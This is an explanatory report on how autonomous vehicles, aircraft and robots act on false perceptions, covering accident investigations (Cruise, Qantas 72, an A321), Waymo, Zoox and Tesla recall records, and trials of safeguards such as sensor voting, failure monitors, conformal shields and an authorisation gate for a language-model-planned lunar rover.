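### Did anything on the taxi fail?

The engineering consultants found no hardware or software failure. Koopman argues that this finding shows why safety engineers have to look beyond defects to functional insufficiencies. He does not claim that the consultants overlooked a broken part, but the two positions have different implications for repairs, because "no failure" suggests that there is nothing to fix.

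The consultants' report itself contains evidence for Koopman's case. It acknowledges the map error and concludes that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not have driven on without investigating. It also lists as a contributing factor the car's failure to anticipate that the woman might enter its lane.

A second disagreement is over whether Cruise could have foreseen the crash. The lawyers emphasise in their report that it would not have happened if the Nissan had not hit the woman first. Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect a car to track a pedestrian through such a collision. Koopman replies that a driverless car will regularly meet dangers that others have created, and that this car had clear warnings. The taxi had recorded the woman stopping in the Nissan's lane, and its camera had captured the Nissan hitting her.

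Koopman also criticises the taxi for speeding up while the pedestrian was still crossing its lane. The software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time, but California law requires drivers to slow down when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The taxi's situation model was accurate at this stage, so Koopman is faulting its rule rather than its perception.

The most important part of the dispute is about the taxi's second movement, which began a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the taxi was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited for their approval. Cruise had a reason to avoid long stops, because the city had criticised its cars for blocking traffic and hindering emergency services. Choosing between stopping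 and pulling over is a general problem with fallback manoeuvres, but in this case waiting a few seconds would have given a person time to intervene.

Koopman's argument is strongest here because it does not require foreseeing that one car might throw a pedestrian into the path of another. The taxi braked because something in the road might be a person, then hit the object and drove on without establishing what it was. If the possibility of a person justified an emergency stop, it also justified staying still after the impact.

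Both sides relied on incomplete or potentially biased sources. Cruise commissioned the two reports while it was trying to regain regulators' trust, and parts of the consultants' report are blacked out. Koopman relied on the same reports and advises readers to assume that they present the company as favourably as possible. The reports' admissions are therefore more credible than their excuses.

### What one accident can show

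A good investigation can show that a particular error led to a particular action. The evidence is strongest for Qantas 72, because the simulation reproduced the recorded elevator movement and separate tests ruled out turbulence and the pilots' inputs as causes. For the Uber crash, the car's data show every change in how it classified the pedestrian, but investigators have to calculate what difference an accurate prediction would have made. The Cruise timeline is detailed but partly redacted, and evidence for the crucial step in JetBlue 1230 is still missing.

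Investigators can establish how a false reading affected an aircraft's controls without establishing what caused it. They know how the spikes on Qantas 72 got past the filter, but not what triggered them. After the Ethiopian Airlines crash, Ethiopia's investigators blamed an electrical fault for the false angle, while their US and French counterparts thought something, probably a bird, had hit the sensor. Either cause would have had the same effect on MCAS.

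Accident investigations do not show how often such errors cause harm, because investigators select cases by their outcome. They examine a flight when a false reading leads to injuries, and may never hear of similar readings that had no effect. The data unit on Qantas 72 had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in 2006, and a unit on another Qantas aircraft did so in December 2008, but neither failure caused a pitch-down.

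Estimating an accident rate requires knowing how long the machines operated without an accident. The ATSB counted three such failures in more than 128 million hours of operation of this type of data unit, and one resulting accident in more than 28 million flight hours. A single accident still leaves the rate very uncertain. If such accidents occur at random, the 95% confidence interval for one in 28 million hours runs from one per 1.1 billion hours to one per 5 million hours.

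The relevant exposure is harder to measure for the driverless cars, because the risk of this kind of crash depends on how often a person crossed in front of one of them away from a crosswalk. Uber's fleet had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times, but most of those trips may have involved no such encounter.

### The effect of hindsight

Airbus's peer reviews, safety assessment and simulations in 1991 and 1992 all missed the problem later seen on Qantas 72, where a filter with a 1.2-second hold received two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Such a pair looks like an obvious test for the filter now, but people tend to judge an event as more predictable once they know it happened, a tendency called hindsight bias. Engineers had considered whether two data units could fail together in the same way, and judged it extremely improbable. They had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit,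 a fault nobody had encountered at the time.

Tests after an accident can have the same bias. Four days after the Tempe crash, police drove the car towards an officer standing by the road with a bicycle, and the driver reported seeing the officer from 194 m away. The lighting was the same as on the night of the crash, but the car was moving at 5 mph and the driver presumably knew that someone would be there. The test shows that a person was visible at that distance, but it doesn't show when an ordinary driver would have noticed one.

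Hindsight also makes warning signs look more informative than they were. An accident report can show that a sign W preceded a crash, but a designer needs to know how often a crash follows the sign:

P(crash | W) = P(W | crash) × P(crash) / P(W)

Suppose a pedestrian pauses in the next lane on one trip in 100, and on one trip in a million this leads to a crash like the one in San Francisco. Although every such crash would follow a pause, only one pause in 10,000 would lead to a crash. A car that made an emergency stop for every pause would stop unnecessarily 9,999 times for each crash it prevented, and some of those stops could cause other crashes. Slowing down a little would be easier to justify because each false alarm would do much less harm.

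The same calculation gives a different answer for what the taxi did after the impact. Cars rarely hit an unidentified object in the road, so P(W) is small, and the chance that the object is a person is much higher than on an ordinary trip. Requiring the car to wait for a remote operator after such an impact would seldom delay traffic, and a designer could have worked that out before the crash.

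## Fleet records: recalls, incident counts and bug reports

To learn how often robots misapply their rules, researchers need records from many machines, including those that harmed no one. Some of the most detailed public records for driverless cars are recall filings, in which a company describes a safety defect to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The repair is often a software update, and the recall count includes all cars running the software, whether or not they showed the defect.

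| Recall | Cars | What happened | Was the car's situation model wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, December 2025 | About 3,000 | Cars stopped for school buses, then set off too early | Unclear |
| Waymo, May 2026 | 3,791 | A car detected flood water, slowed down and drove on | Apparently not |
| Waymo, June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered closed freeway work zones 13 times | In at least six cases |
| Zoox, July 2026 | 105 | A car drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke | Yes |
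| Waymo, November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times | Probably in most cases |
| Waymo, November 2026 | 4,488 | A car stopped for a police officer, lost sight of the officer and drove on | Yes |

### Two ways into a closed work zone

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the 13 entries into work zones happened because its cars failed to recognise the zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

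Only the failure to recognise the zone is a perception error. If a car's situation model (ŝ) omits the closure, the car does not apply its rule against entering closed lanes, even if the rule is sound. A car that recognises the closure but enters it to avoid a lesser hazard has an accurate model but ranks the hazards wrongly, which is an error in R.

A perception error can cause a bad ranking if the car overestimates the other hazard, as the warehouse robot did with the forklift. Waymo does not describe the other hazards, but its update changed the priority of work zones as well as improving recognition, which suggests that the ranking itself was at fault.

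In six of the filing's 13 entries, all in Phoenix in April, the cars drove past ramp closure signs they had not recognised. In the other seven, in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, they drove between cones, and Waymo blames one of the two causes "and/or" the other. Perception errors therefore contributed to at least six entries and possibly to all 13.

Waymo's update also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a work zone. The company also improved how it identifies planned closures in advance, which could protect a car that misses the signs.

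Every driverless Waymo had the new software by 29 June, but the problem returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the cars in the first eight incidents failed to correctly recognise lanes closed off by cones, patrol cars or work vehicles. Waymo tightened its restrictions on freeway driving on 6 November, three days before the last three incidents.

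*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes one incident that didn't involve roadworks. A Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway rides in other states, and at the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix.

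Waymo's cars made 13 entries in 38 days in the spring, before the June update, and 11 in 40 days in the autumn, after it. The similar counts don't mean the update had no effect, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and its fleet has grown since. Without the number of freeway miles driven in each period, it is impossible to tell whether entries per mile rose or fell.

### Flood water, smoke and a hidden officer

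The flood recall began with an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The car had registered the hazard, so the likely fault is a rule that allowed it to slow down when it should have stopped. But Waymo does not say how deep the car estimated the water to be, and an underestimate would make this partly a perception error. As an interim remedy, the company keeps its cars away from faster roads when and where they are likely to flood, which does not require knowing which fault was responsible.

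Zoox's recall is a clearer case of a missed hazard. An empty Zoox robotaxi drove into an emergency scene on 20 June because heavy smoke hid the scene and no cones marked it off. The car then braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. This looks like a functional insufficiency, since Zoox mentions no broken sensor and fixed the defect with new software.

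According to Tiền Phong, the recall over hand signals concerns a fault Waymo found in its software, which did not reliably retain a police officer's command while the officer was out of sight. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic. The car correctly stopped for an officer, but cross-traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction appeared clear, and the car drove forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

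Trackers bridge similar gaps for pedestrians and cars, whose last known positions become less useful with every second. An officer's order to stop, however, remains in force until the officer changes it or leaves, so the software has to store the order separately from its record of the officer and work out when the order has expired.

The school bus recall is harder to classify. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo acknowledges that its cars stopped for buses but sometimes set off again while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. Waymo also mentions features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, so two rules may have conflicted. The update meant to fix this may not have worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report, says that NHTSA opened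 a new inquiry in November 2026 and that most of the violations happened after the update.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

NHTSA is also investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software detects when its cameras' view is poor. FSD steers and brakes under a driver's supervision and relies entirely on cameras. Glare, fog or dust can obscure their view, so Tesla added a system that should detect the problem and warn the driver. The rule "warn the driver when visibility is poor" is sound, but the software can apply it only if its situation model includes the condition of its cameras.

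NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the impact. NHTSA also found other crashes in Tesla's records in which the software lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. This resembles a common-cause failure. Glare can hide the vehicle ahead, and if the software does not recognise the glare, it also fails to warn the driver, who could have braked.

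Tesla began developing an update to the warning system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026 and estimates that it covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla about the trade-off between missed stops and false stops. It asks which updates since April 2023 reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they changed the number of real hazards that the software missed. It also asks why Tesla changed the visibility warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. The letter reports no findings on these points. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, and by early December NHTSA did not appear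 to have closed the investigation or announced a recall.

These nine cases are not enough to calculate a crash rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. In the July letter, NHTSA also requests the miles driven each month in each driving mode, which are needed to calculate a rate.

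### How a safer car can keep making the same mistake

Waymo's recalls seem to conflict with its safety record. The company's own analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and shows 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Potter also cites Waymo's figure of a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

Both can be true because the 82% is an average over every kind of driving. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over the same miles, one of them in a freeway work zone. Waymo's cars would then have had 18. If the cars were ten times as dangerous as people in freeway work zones, 10 of those 18 crashes would have happened there and 8 everywhere else, where people would have had 99. The cars would still be much safer overall, despite being much worse in work zones. These numbers are hypothetical,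 and nothing in the recalls shows that Waymo's cars are this dangerous in work zones.

The two records also cover different events. Entering a work zone without injuring anyone doesn't affect the injury rate, and the autumn entries came after the period Waymo analysed. Freeway rides began only in 2025, so they probably make up a small share of the miles. A lower crash rate also doesn't show that the cars perceive the road better than people do. Eliminating drunk driving and phone use at the wheel could prevent many crashes even if the cars are worse at recognising a closed lane.

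Waymo reports no collisions in the 11 autumn entries, but this is too few to establish that such entries are safe. If each one carries an independent risk p of a collision, the chance of 11 without any is

(1 − p)¹¹

This is still 5% when p is 24%, so the record cannot rule out a risk of nearly one in four per entry. It is even weaker evidence if several cars entered the same zone under the same conditions, because their outcomes are not independent.

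A company's comparison of its cars with human drivers is also misleading unless the drivers and crashes are comparable. Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* describes Waymo's method as comparatively rigorous and finds serious faults in Tesla's. Tesla counted only its crashes that set off an airbag, but compared them with a national rate that included much milder crashes. It also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks newer safety features. Both choices make Tesla's software appear safer than it is.

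Raw crash counts can mislead in the opposite direction. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 536 (94%) of the 572 crashes with autonomous vehicles recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November, but that percentage means little without each company's share of the miles. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per million miles has been falling.

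### Causes that the records do not separate

These totals don't show how many crashes began with a perception error. The recall form has a field for the cause of the defect, but it is empty in the filings on work zones, floods and smoke. NHTSA's categories are also broad. In its letters acknowledging the recalls, NHTSA (2026) lists Waymo's work-zone recall under self-driving software, and NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) puts Zoox's smoke recall in the same category. Counting recalls by component would therefore not distinguish a car that ranked hazards badly from one that never detected them.

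Descriptions of a crash can be just as ambiguous. Waymo recalled 1,212 cars in 2025 after 16 minor collisions with gates, chains and similar obstacles. NHTSA officials noted that several of the objects in the crashes they were investigating were clearly visible, according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*. The car's situation model may still have omitted an object that a person could see, or the car may have detected the object and misjudged the gap.

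Companies also withhold information. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) covers redacted federal records of crashes in which Tesla recorded its driver-assistance software as active. UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity during fatal crash in Florida* describes a crash on 30 September in which a Tesla left the road and hit a traffic light pole, killing a passenger. Tesla confirmed that the software was active, but kept its description of the crash and the software version confidential. The public record therefore does not show whether the software misperceived the road, followed a bad rule or had nothing to do with the crash.

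Bug reports have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* could separate errors about the robot's own state from errors about its surroundings, but it counts each defect once, whether the defect affected one laboratory robot or a thousand warehouse robots. Its figures therefore do not show which kind of error is more common in working robots.

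A company will also seem to make more errors if it has to report more of them or looks harder for them. Zoox had to tell NHTSA about its single, harmless encounter with smoke because it operates under a federal exemption programme. Waymo owns its whole fleet and can search every car's data for similar events, but Tesla, whose customers own their cars, could not identify all the relevant crashes.

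Errors that hurt no one are the most likely to go unrecorded. Waymo identified only one collision caused by a car failing to retain an officer's signal. If one in 50 such lapses leads to a collision, there would have been about 50 lapses, and in the other 49 the car would have driven through an empty junction. The work zone entries became public without a collision, but they were obvious violations that police, road workers and passengers could see.

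California has long collected reports of disengagements, in which a test driver takes over or the software hands back control. These reports could capture some errors before they do harm, but their number depends partly on how cautious the test drivers are, and a driver who takes over early may never learn what the car would have done. False stops are especially easy to miss in all these records. A car that brakes on an empty road for an obstacle that isn't there, then continues, has misapplied its rule, but there is no crash to report and a test driver has little reason to take over.

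## Trials of safeguards against acting on false information

To keep a robot from acting on a false reading, engineers can compare sensors, watch for signs of trouble, repair the data, or restrict what the robot may do while its readings are uncertain. Each method has a drawback and depends on an assumption that some of the faults described earlier would violate.

### Cross-checking sensors

Using three sensors protects against a fault in one of them. On Qantas 72, only one of the three data units was wrong. But two of the three angle-of-attack sensors were wrong on an Airbus A321 that left Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board, according to an interim report by BFU (2015), the German air accident investigation bureau.

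The sensors are small vanes that turn with the airflow. About eight minutes after take-off, two of them froze and kept indicating 4.2 and 4.6 degrees. The stall protection did not react at first, because these were ordinary values for the climb. But the limit at which it acts falls as the aircraft's speed gets closer to the speed of sound. A few minutes later the limit had fallen to 4.2 degrees, while the computers were still using an angle of 4.5. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain had to pull the stick fully back to level off, then keep pulling for almost an hour.

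A minute into the descent, the computers rejected the third sensor, the only one still working. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, the software treated two similar values as correct. The rejection didn't cause the dive, because the computers were already using only the first two sensors. Using the median, which would have protected Qantas 72, would probably not have helped either. When two sensors are stuck close together, the median is one of the stuck values unless the true value lies between them.

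Voting among sensors relies on them failing separately, but two similar vanes in the same freezing air may fail together. The US Department of Transportation later published a rule requiring the replacement of certain angle-of-attack sensors, which addresses this shared weakness directly.

Different kinds of sensors share fewer weaknesses, but combining them doesn't always hide a fault. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* ran Baidu's software through the same scenes with and without a camera or lidar fault to identify the safety violations the fault caused. More than 60% of the violations found in simulation also occurred with a real vehicle. Possenti and colleagues point out that even when fusion works, it can mask a fault without identifying the faulty sensor, so the car keeps driving with less protection than its designers intended.

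A robot can also check a sensor against its own movements. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) describes a method that predicts what the perception system would output under each of several possible faults, and uses the robot's control commands to make the faults easier to tell apart. For example, if a warehouse robot's range sensor has frozen at 3 m, the reading looks normal while the robot stands still. If the robot backs up half a metre and the reading is still 3 m, either something is wrong or the object ahead has followed it. This test is safe only if the robot has room to move, which it may not be able to confirm with a faulty range sensor.

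### Monitors that raise an alarm

A monitor watches for signs that the robot is in trouble, such as input unlike anything in its successful runs. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) gives the general form. The monitor turns everything the robot has observed and done up to time t, written τ_t, into a number s(τ_t) that measures how far the run departs from successful ones. It raises the alarm when this number first exceeds a threshold δ:

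T = min { t : s(τ_t) > δ }

A lower threshold catches failures earlier but produces more false alarms.

Some monitors detect most failures but also stop some successful runs. *OGAM* (2026) tracks which objects a robot policy's network attends to. In tests with four policies, it detected 87% to 100% of failures and stopped 3% to 5% of successful runs, though according to the paper these observed rates don't establish a bound. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines a check on whether the robot's behaviour is consistent over time with a vision-language model that judges whether the task is progressing. The robot stops if either detector flags a problem, which usually increases false alarms. Together the detectors caught every failure, but false alarms rose to 13%.

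An accurate alarm can still be useless if it comes too late or if the response does more harm than the failure. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this by saving the state of a simulated robot at many points in each attempt and replaying the rest with different responses, 128,340 times in all. They also calculated the loss from stopping the robot and starting again whenever the alarm sounds, counting each reset as 1 unit and a typical successful attempt as 0.1. The table applies their figures for OpenVLA-OFT to 1,000 attempts. The real monitor raises an alarm when the robot's hand has stopped moving for too long.

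| Per 1,000 attempts | Perfect monitor | Real monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 137 | 137 |
| Failures stopped | 137 | 121 |
| Average saving per stopped failure | 0.23 resets | 0.09 resets |
| Total saving | 31 resets | 11 resets |
| False alarms that would cancel the saving | 25 | 9 |
| False alarms raised | 0 | 63 |

Each false alarm adds about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to reset and repeat a task it was about to complete. Even a monitor that detected every failure immediately could interrupt only about 3% of successful attempts before false alarms outweighed the savings. The real monitor interrupted 7.25%. None of the monitors in the study produced a net saving for the two strong policies. One did for a deliberately weakened policy that failed in 34% of attempts, where there was more to save.

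This calculation counts only time because every failure in the study was a robot running out of time. Suppose that each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and that the alarm always came early enough to prevent it. By the same formula, the real monitor could then raise about 94 false alarms without a net loss, which is more than it raised. A monitor may therefore be well worth using near a person even if it wastes time on a sorting task.

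Early alarms are hard to achieve. Only 14 of 66 failures had any point from which the policy had a reasonable chance of finishing if it carried on. The number rose to 34 when the arm first performed a short scripted manoeuvre, pausing, letting go if necessary and drawing back. Thresholds are also hard to set. One type of monitor, tuned to interrupt 5% of successful attempts, interrupted 26.5% of them on new data. A monitor for unfamiliar input has to learn what is familiar, so distribution shift affects it too.

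### Repairing the picture

A robot can try to clean up its camera image before using it, rather than stopping. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) placed a separate network, the Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT), between the camera and the policy. They trained it on 48,660 pairs of clean and damaged images to recover the clean image from the damaged one. The policy stays unchanged, and the repair takes 10 to 50 milliseconds per image.

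The table shows success rates for π0.5 on ten long LIBERO tasks and for SmolVLA on Meta-World, another set of simulated tasks.

| Damage to the image | π0.5 | π0.5 with repair | SmolVLA | SmolVLA with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 89% | 58% | 47% |
| Black square in the centre | 65% | 89% | 33% | 41% |
| Gaussian noise | 87% | 79% | 28% | 35% |
| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62% | 89% | 20% | 41% |
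| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2% | 87% | 21% | 32% |
| Water drops | 68% | 87% | 40% | 43% |

The repair restored almost all of π0.5's performance under the worst damage. But it made π0.5 perform worse under noise that the policy already tolerated, although the paper lists this result as a recovery. It also lowered SmolVLA's score on clean images by 11 points. The paper suggests switching the repair on only when the robot detects damage. That would avoid the loss on clean images, but the repair would then depend on another monitor.

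CRT also trained on the same tasks and the same five kinds of damage that the tests used. As with policies trained on altered pictures, the results therefore don't show how it would handle other kinds of damage.

The result for the black square calls for caution because the square covers the middle of the picture, where the objects usually are, and no processing can recover what the camera didn't record. CRT fills the gap with whatever is most likely given its training. This is nearly always right in a simulator that repeats ten tasks, but in a warehouse CRT could fill a hidden patch of floor with more floor even if a person is standing there. The repaired image may also pass a monitor that would have raised an alarm at the black square.

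### Shields and sets of possible states

A safety shield restricts the robot's actions without changing its data. For each situation, it lists the actions that are safe enough and blocks the rest. A simple shield uses the list for the robot's best estimate of the situation, so it uses the wrong list when that estimate is wrong.

Conformal prediction replaces the single estimate with a set of possible situations, chosen so that the set contains the true one at a selected rate. The designer first runs the perception network on labelled images that it didn't train on. Each image gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true situation. With n images and a permitted error rate α, the designer takes the score at position

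k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

in the list from lowest to highest, where the brackets mean rounding up. If this score is q, the set for any new image contains every situation with a probability of at least 1 − q. The true situation is then in the set with a probability of at least 1 − α.

Suppose the warehouse robot's designer has 19 labelled images and wants the set to be right 90% of the time. The 18th score is 0.85, so the set includes every situation with a probability of at least 15%. The robot then sees an unclear image:

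| Situation | Probability | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| The aisle is clear | 70% | Drive or stop |
| A person is ahead | 20% | Stop |
| A forklift is close behind | 10% | Drive |

If the robot acted on its best estimate, it might drive. The conformal set contains the first two situations, and only stopping is safe in both. If the designer instead asks for 95% coverage, the relevant score is the 19th, say 0.93. The set then includes every situation with a probability above 7%, which adds the forklift. No action is safe in all three situations, so the robot cannot choose one.

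In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) found both effects in a simulated aircraft that had to follow the centre line of a taxiway. A small wheeled robot with a camera stood in for the aircraft, and a network sorted its images into 15 combinations of position and heading. The shield allowed an action only if the risk of failure within five steps, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards, stayed below a limit of 10%, 20% or 30%. Scarbro and colleagues then calculated the outcomes over up to 30 steps.

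The aircraft generally left the taxiway less often when its shield used conformal sets than when the shield relied on the best estimate. At 95% coverage, the aircraft also completed more runs. At 99% and 99.5%, it left the taxiway even less often but got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than without the sets.

The guarantee also has limits. It holds on average across images, so if people appear in 1% of images, the sets could omit every person and still be right 99% of the time. It applies to each image separately. If errors are independent, sets that are each right 95% of the time would all be right for 30 images in a row only 21% of the time. The guarantee also assumes that new images resemble the labelled ones. A cracked lens would violate that assumption, and the shield can too, because changing the aircraft's path changes the images its camera records.

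Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit on the total risk only for an agent that perceives perfectly and never gets stuck. If each action may carry a risk of λ, the chance of failure within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

For λ = 10% and 30 steps, the bound is 96%, so it offers little reassurance even then. The paper leaves a guarantee for imperfect perception to future work.

### Authorising one action at a time

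The same idea applies to robots whose planner is a black box. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) reviews ways to put a separate check between a model's proposed action and the robot's motors. The check can authorise the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback or ask a person. A "silent failure" occurs when the system appears to be working but authorises an action that the true situation doesn't permit or that its evidence is too weak to support.

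A cautious check authorises an action only if it is safe in every state that the evidence leaves open. Or gives the example of a robot driving at v = 1.2 m/s that reacts in τ = 0.25 s, brakes at a = 1.6 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.2 m. It needs

vτ + v²/(2a) + 0.2 = 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 m

If an obstruction leaves only 0.8 m that the robot can reliably see is clear, the check should refuse the command. Modifying the command would be enough, though, because the robot needs only 0.76 m of clear space at 1 m/s.

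The check works only if the robot's estimate of its own uncertainty is accurate. If an outdated map shows a clear aisle, the calculation uses a large clearance and the check approves the action. Taiwo and Ekechi's uncertainty margins had the same weakness, since they could not protect people the camera had never located.

### A lunar rover that must know before it acts

Demanding strong evidence for every action is slow, so in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) demand it only where a mistake can't be undone. Their simulated rover maintains an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, plans repairs and deliveries, and a separate program decides whether to carry out each step.

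The program records every fact as true, false or undecided. Only trusted survey data and measurements can settle a fact. The inventory list can't, and neither can the planner's own claims. The program then applies a different test to each type of action:

- It allows a reversible action if none of the action's preconditions is known to be false.
- It allows an irreversible action only if every precondition is known to be true.

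The rover may reach for a spare part where the inventory lists one, because finding the slot empty would only waste some time. Two actions count as irreversible: removing a module from a unit with the power on, which ruins its connector, and handing over cargo, which then locks into place. If a precondition of either action is undecided, the program looks for the quickest measurements that would settle it, such as reading a serial plate, which takes 5.7 seconds.

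If all measurements are correct, this rule prevents the program from ever executing an irreversible action on a false precondition, however bad the plan is. The rule requires every precondition to be recorded as true before such an action, and the program records facts only from trusted data or correct measurements, so whatever it records as true is true.

Huang and colleagues compared their rule with a looser one, which requires only that no precondition be known to be false, and a stricter one, which requires every precondition of every action to be known to be true. The first row of the table comes from a simplified simulation, and the other rows come from 27 runs per rule in a detailed physical simulation.

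| | Huang and colleagues' rule | Looser rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a hazardous action, sound observations | 0 of 21,000 | About 7% | 0 |
| Median mission time | 991 s | 801 s | 1,098 s |
| Median time relative to the fastest run of the same mission | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.50 |
| Successful missions | 25 of 27 | 24 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

False information caused few of the hazardous actions under the looser rule. Huang and colleagues replayed all 2,033 trials in which the rover took a hazardous action under that rule. In 69% of them, the rover had never checked the precondition that turned out to be false, and in another 30% it had checked without getting a clear result. A false inventory entry was responsible in only 12 trials. The looser rule mostly failed by letting the rover act without confirming the precondition, much as a program might treat the lack of an echo as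 evidence that nothing is there.

The proof no longer applies if the measurements can be wrong, so Huang and colleagues also ran trials with false observations. With up to 2% of observations false, the rover executed no hazardous action in 5,000 trials. At 5%, 2 trials in 1,000 contained a hazardous action, and at 10%, 4 in 1,000 did. These counts are too small to show that the risk doubled. The risk stays low because a false observation matters only if the rover relies on it to decide whether a precondition of an irreversible action is met. In the detailed simulation, 0.72% of the rover's observations were wrong.

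However, the trials drew each error independently. Huang and colleagues leave low sunlight and correlated errors to future work.

The measurements made before irreversible actions took only 40 seconds in total over all 27 runs, but getting into position to make them could take much longer. In one delivery, the rover needed an empty gripper to read a plate but had already picked up the cargo. Putting the cargo back, reading the plate and picking the cargo up again took about eight minutes. The mission times exclude the language model's computation, which took a median of 744 seconds per run under this rule and 681 under the looser one.

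The rule also depends on a correct list of irreversible actions. Picking up and placing objects count as reversible, but the rover dropped something in 10 of 196 attempts and could not pick anything up off the ground. Five runs ended because the rover couldn't retrieve what it had dropped, although these drops damaged nothing on the list.

### Choosing a fallback

A robot that detects a problem must then choose whether to stop, pull over or carry on, but it has to base that choice on the same model of the situation that is now in doubt. Cruise's taxi pulled over because its software had misjudged the impact, and this fallback manoeuvre caused further harm.

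Fallbacks are safer when they need less information. After the A321 incident, Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three air data units if the stall protection activated wrongly. This disables the protection without requiring the crew to work out which sensors have frozen. It also leaves the aircraft without protection against a real stall, which is acceptable only because trained pilots are flying it.

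The rover's fallback is to stay where it is, and it has time to ask for help. Some of its irreversible actions need permission from Earth, and an answer takes 308.5 seconds, nearly all of which a flight controller spends reviewing the request. Earth refused about half the requests in 28,000 simulated repairs, and the rover never removed the module without permission. Under the looser rule, it removed the module before the answer arrived in all but one of 28,000 trials, and Earth would have refused in about half of them. If Earth will drop below the horizon before an answer can arrive, the rover reports which action it can't carry out and stops trying.

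People can also repeat a machine's mistake. On the A321, the fault message was about the third sensor, the one that worked. Technicians on the ground suggested checking the readings and, if necessary, switching off that sensor's data unit. The crew did so, without effect. The technicians then worked out that the other two sensors might be frozen, and 55 minutes after the dive began the crew switched off the data unit for one of them and regained normal control. They had time to do this because the captain could hold the aircraft level by hand.

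Whether to wait for a person depends on how soon one can answer. Suppose a driverless car has stopped after an impact, and q is the probability that someone is underneath it. Moving off then costs 1,000 units of harm, while blocking the road costs 1 unit per minute. If a person can answer correctly after T minutes, the car should wait whenever

1,000 q > T

If the answer comes after five seconds, waiting is right when the probability exceeds about 1 in 12,000. If it takes five minutes, the threshold is 1 in 200. Even a very low probability therefore justifies staying still when a car has a quick remote assistant, and the car can leave the decision to someone whose judgement doesn't depend on its classification.

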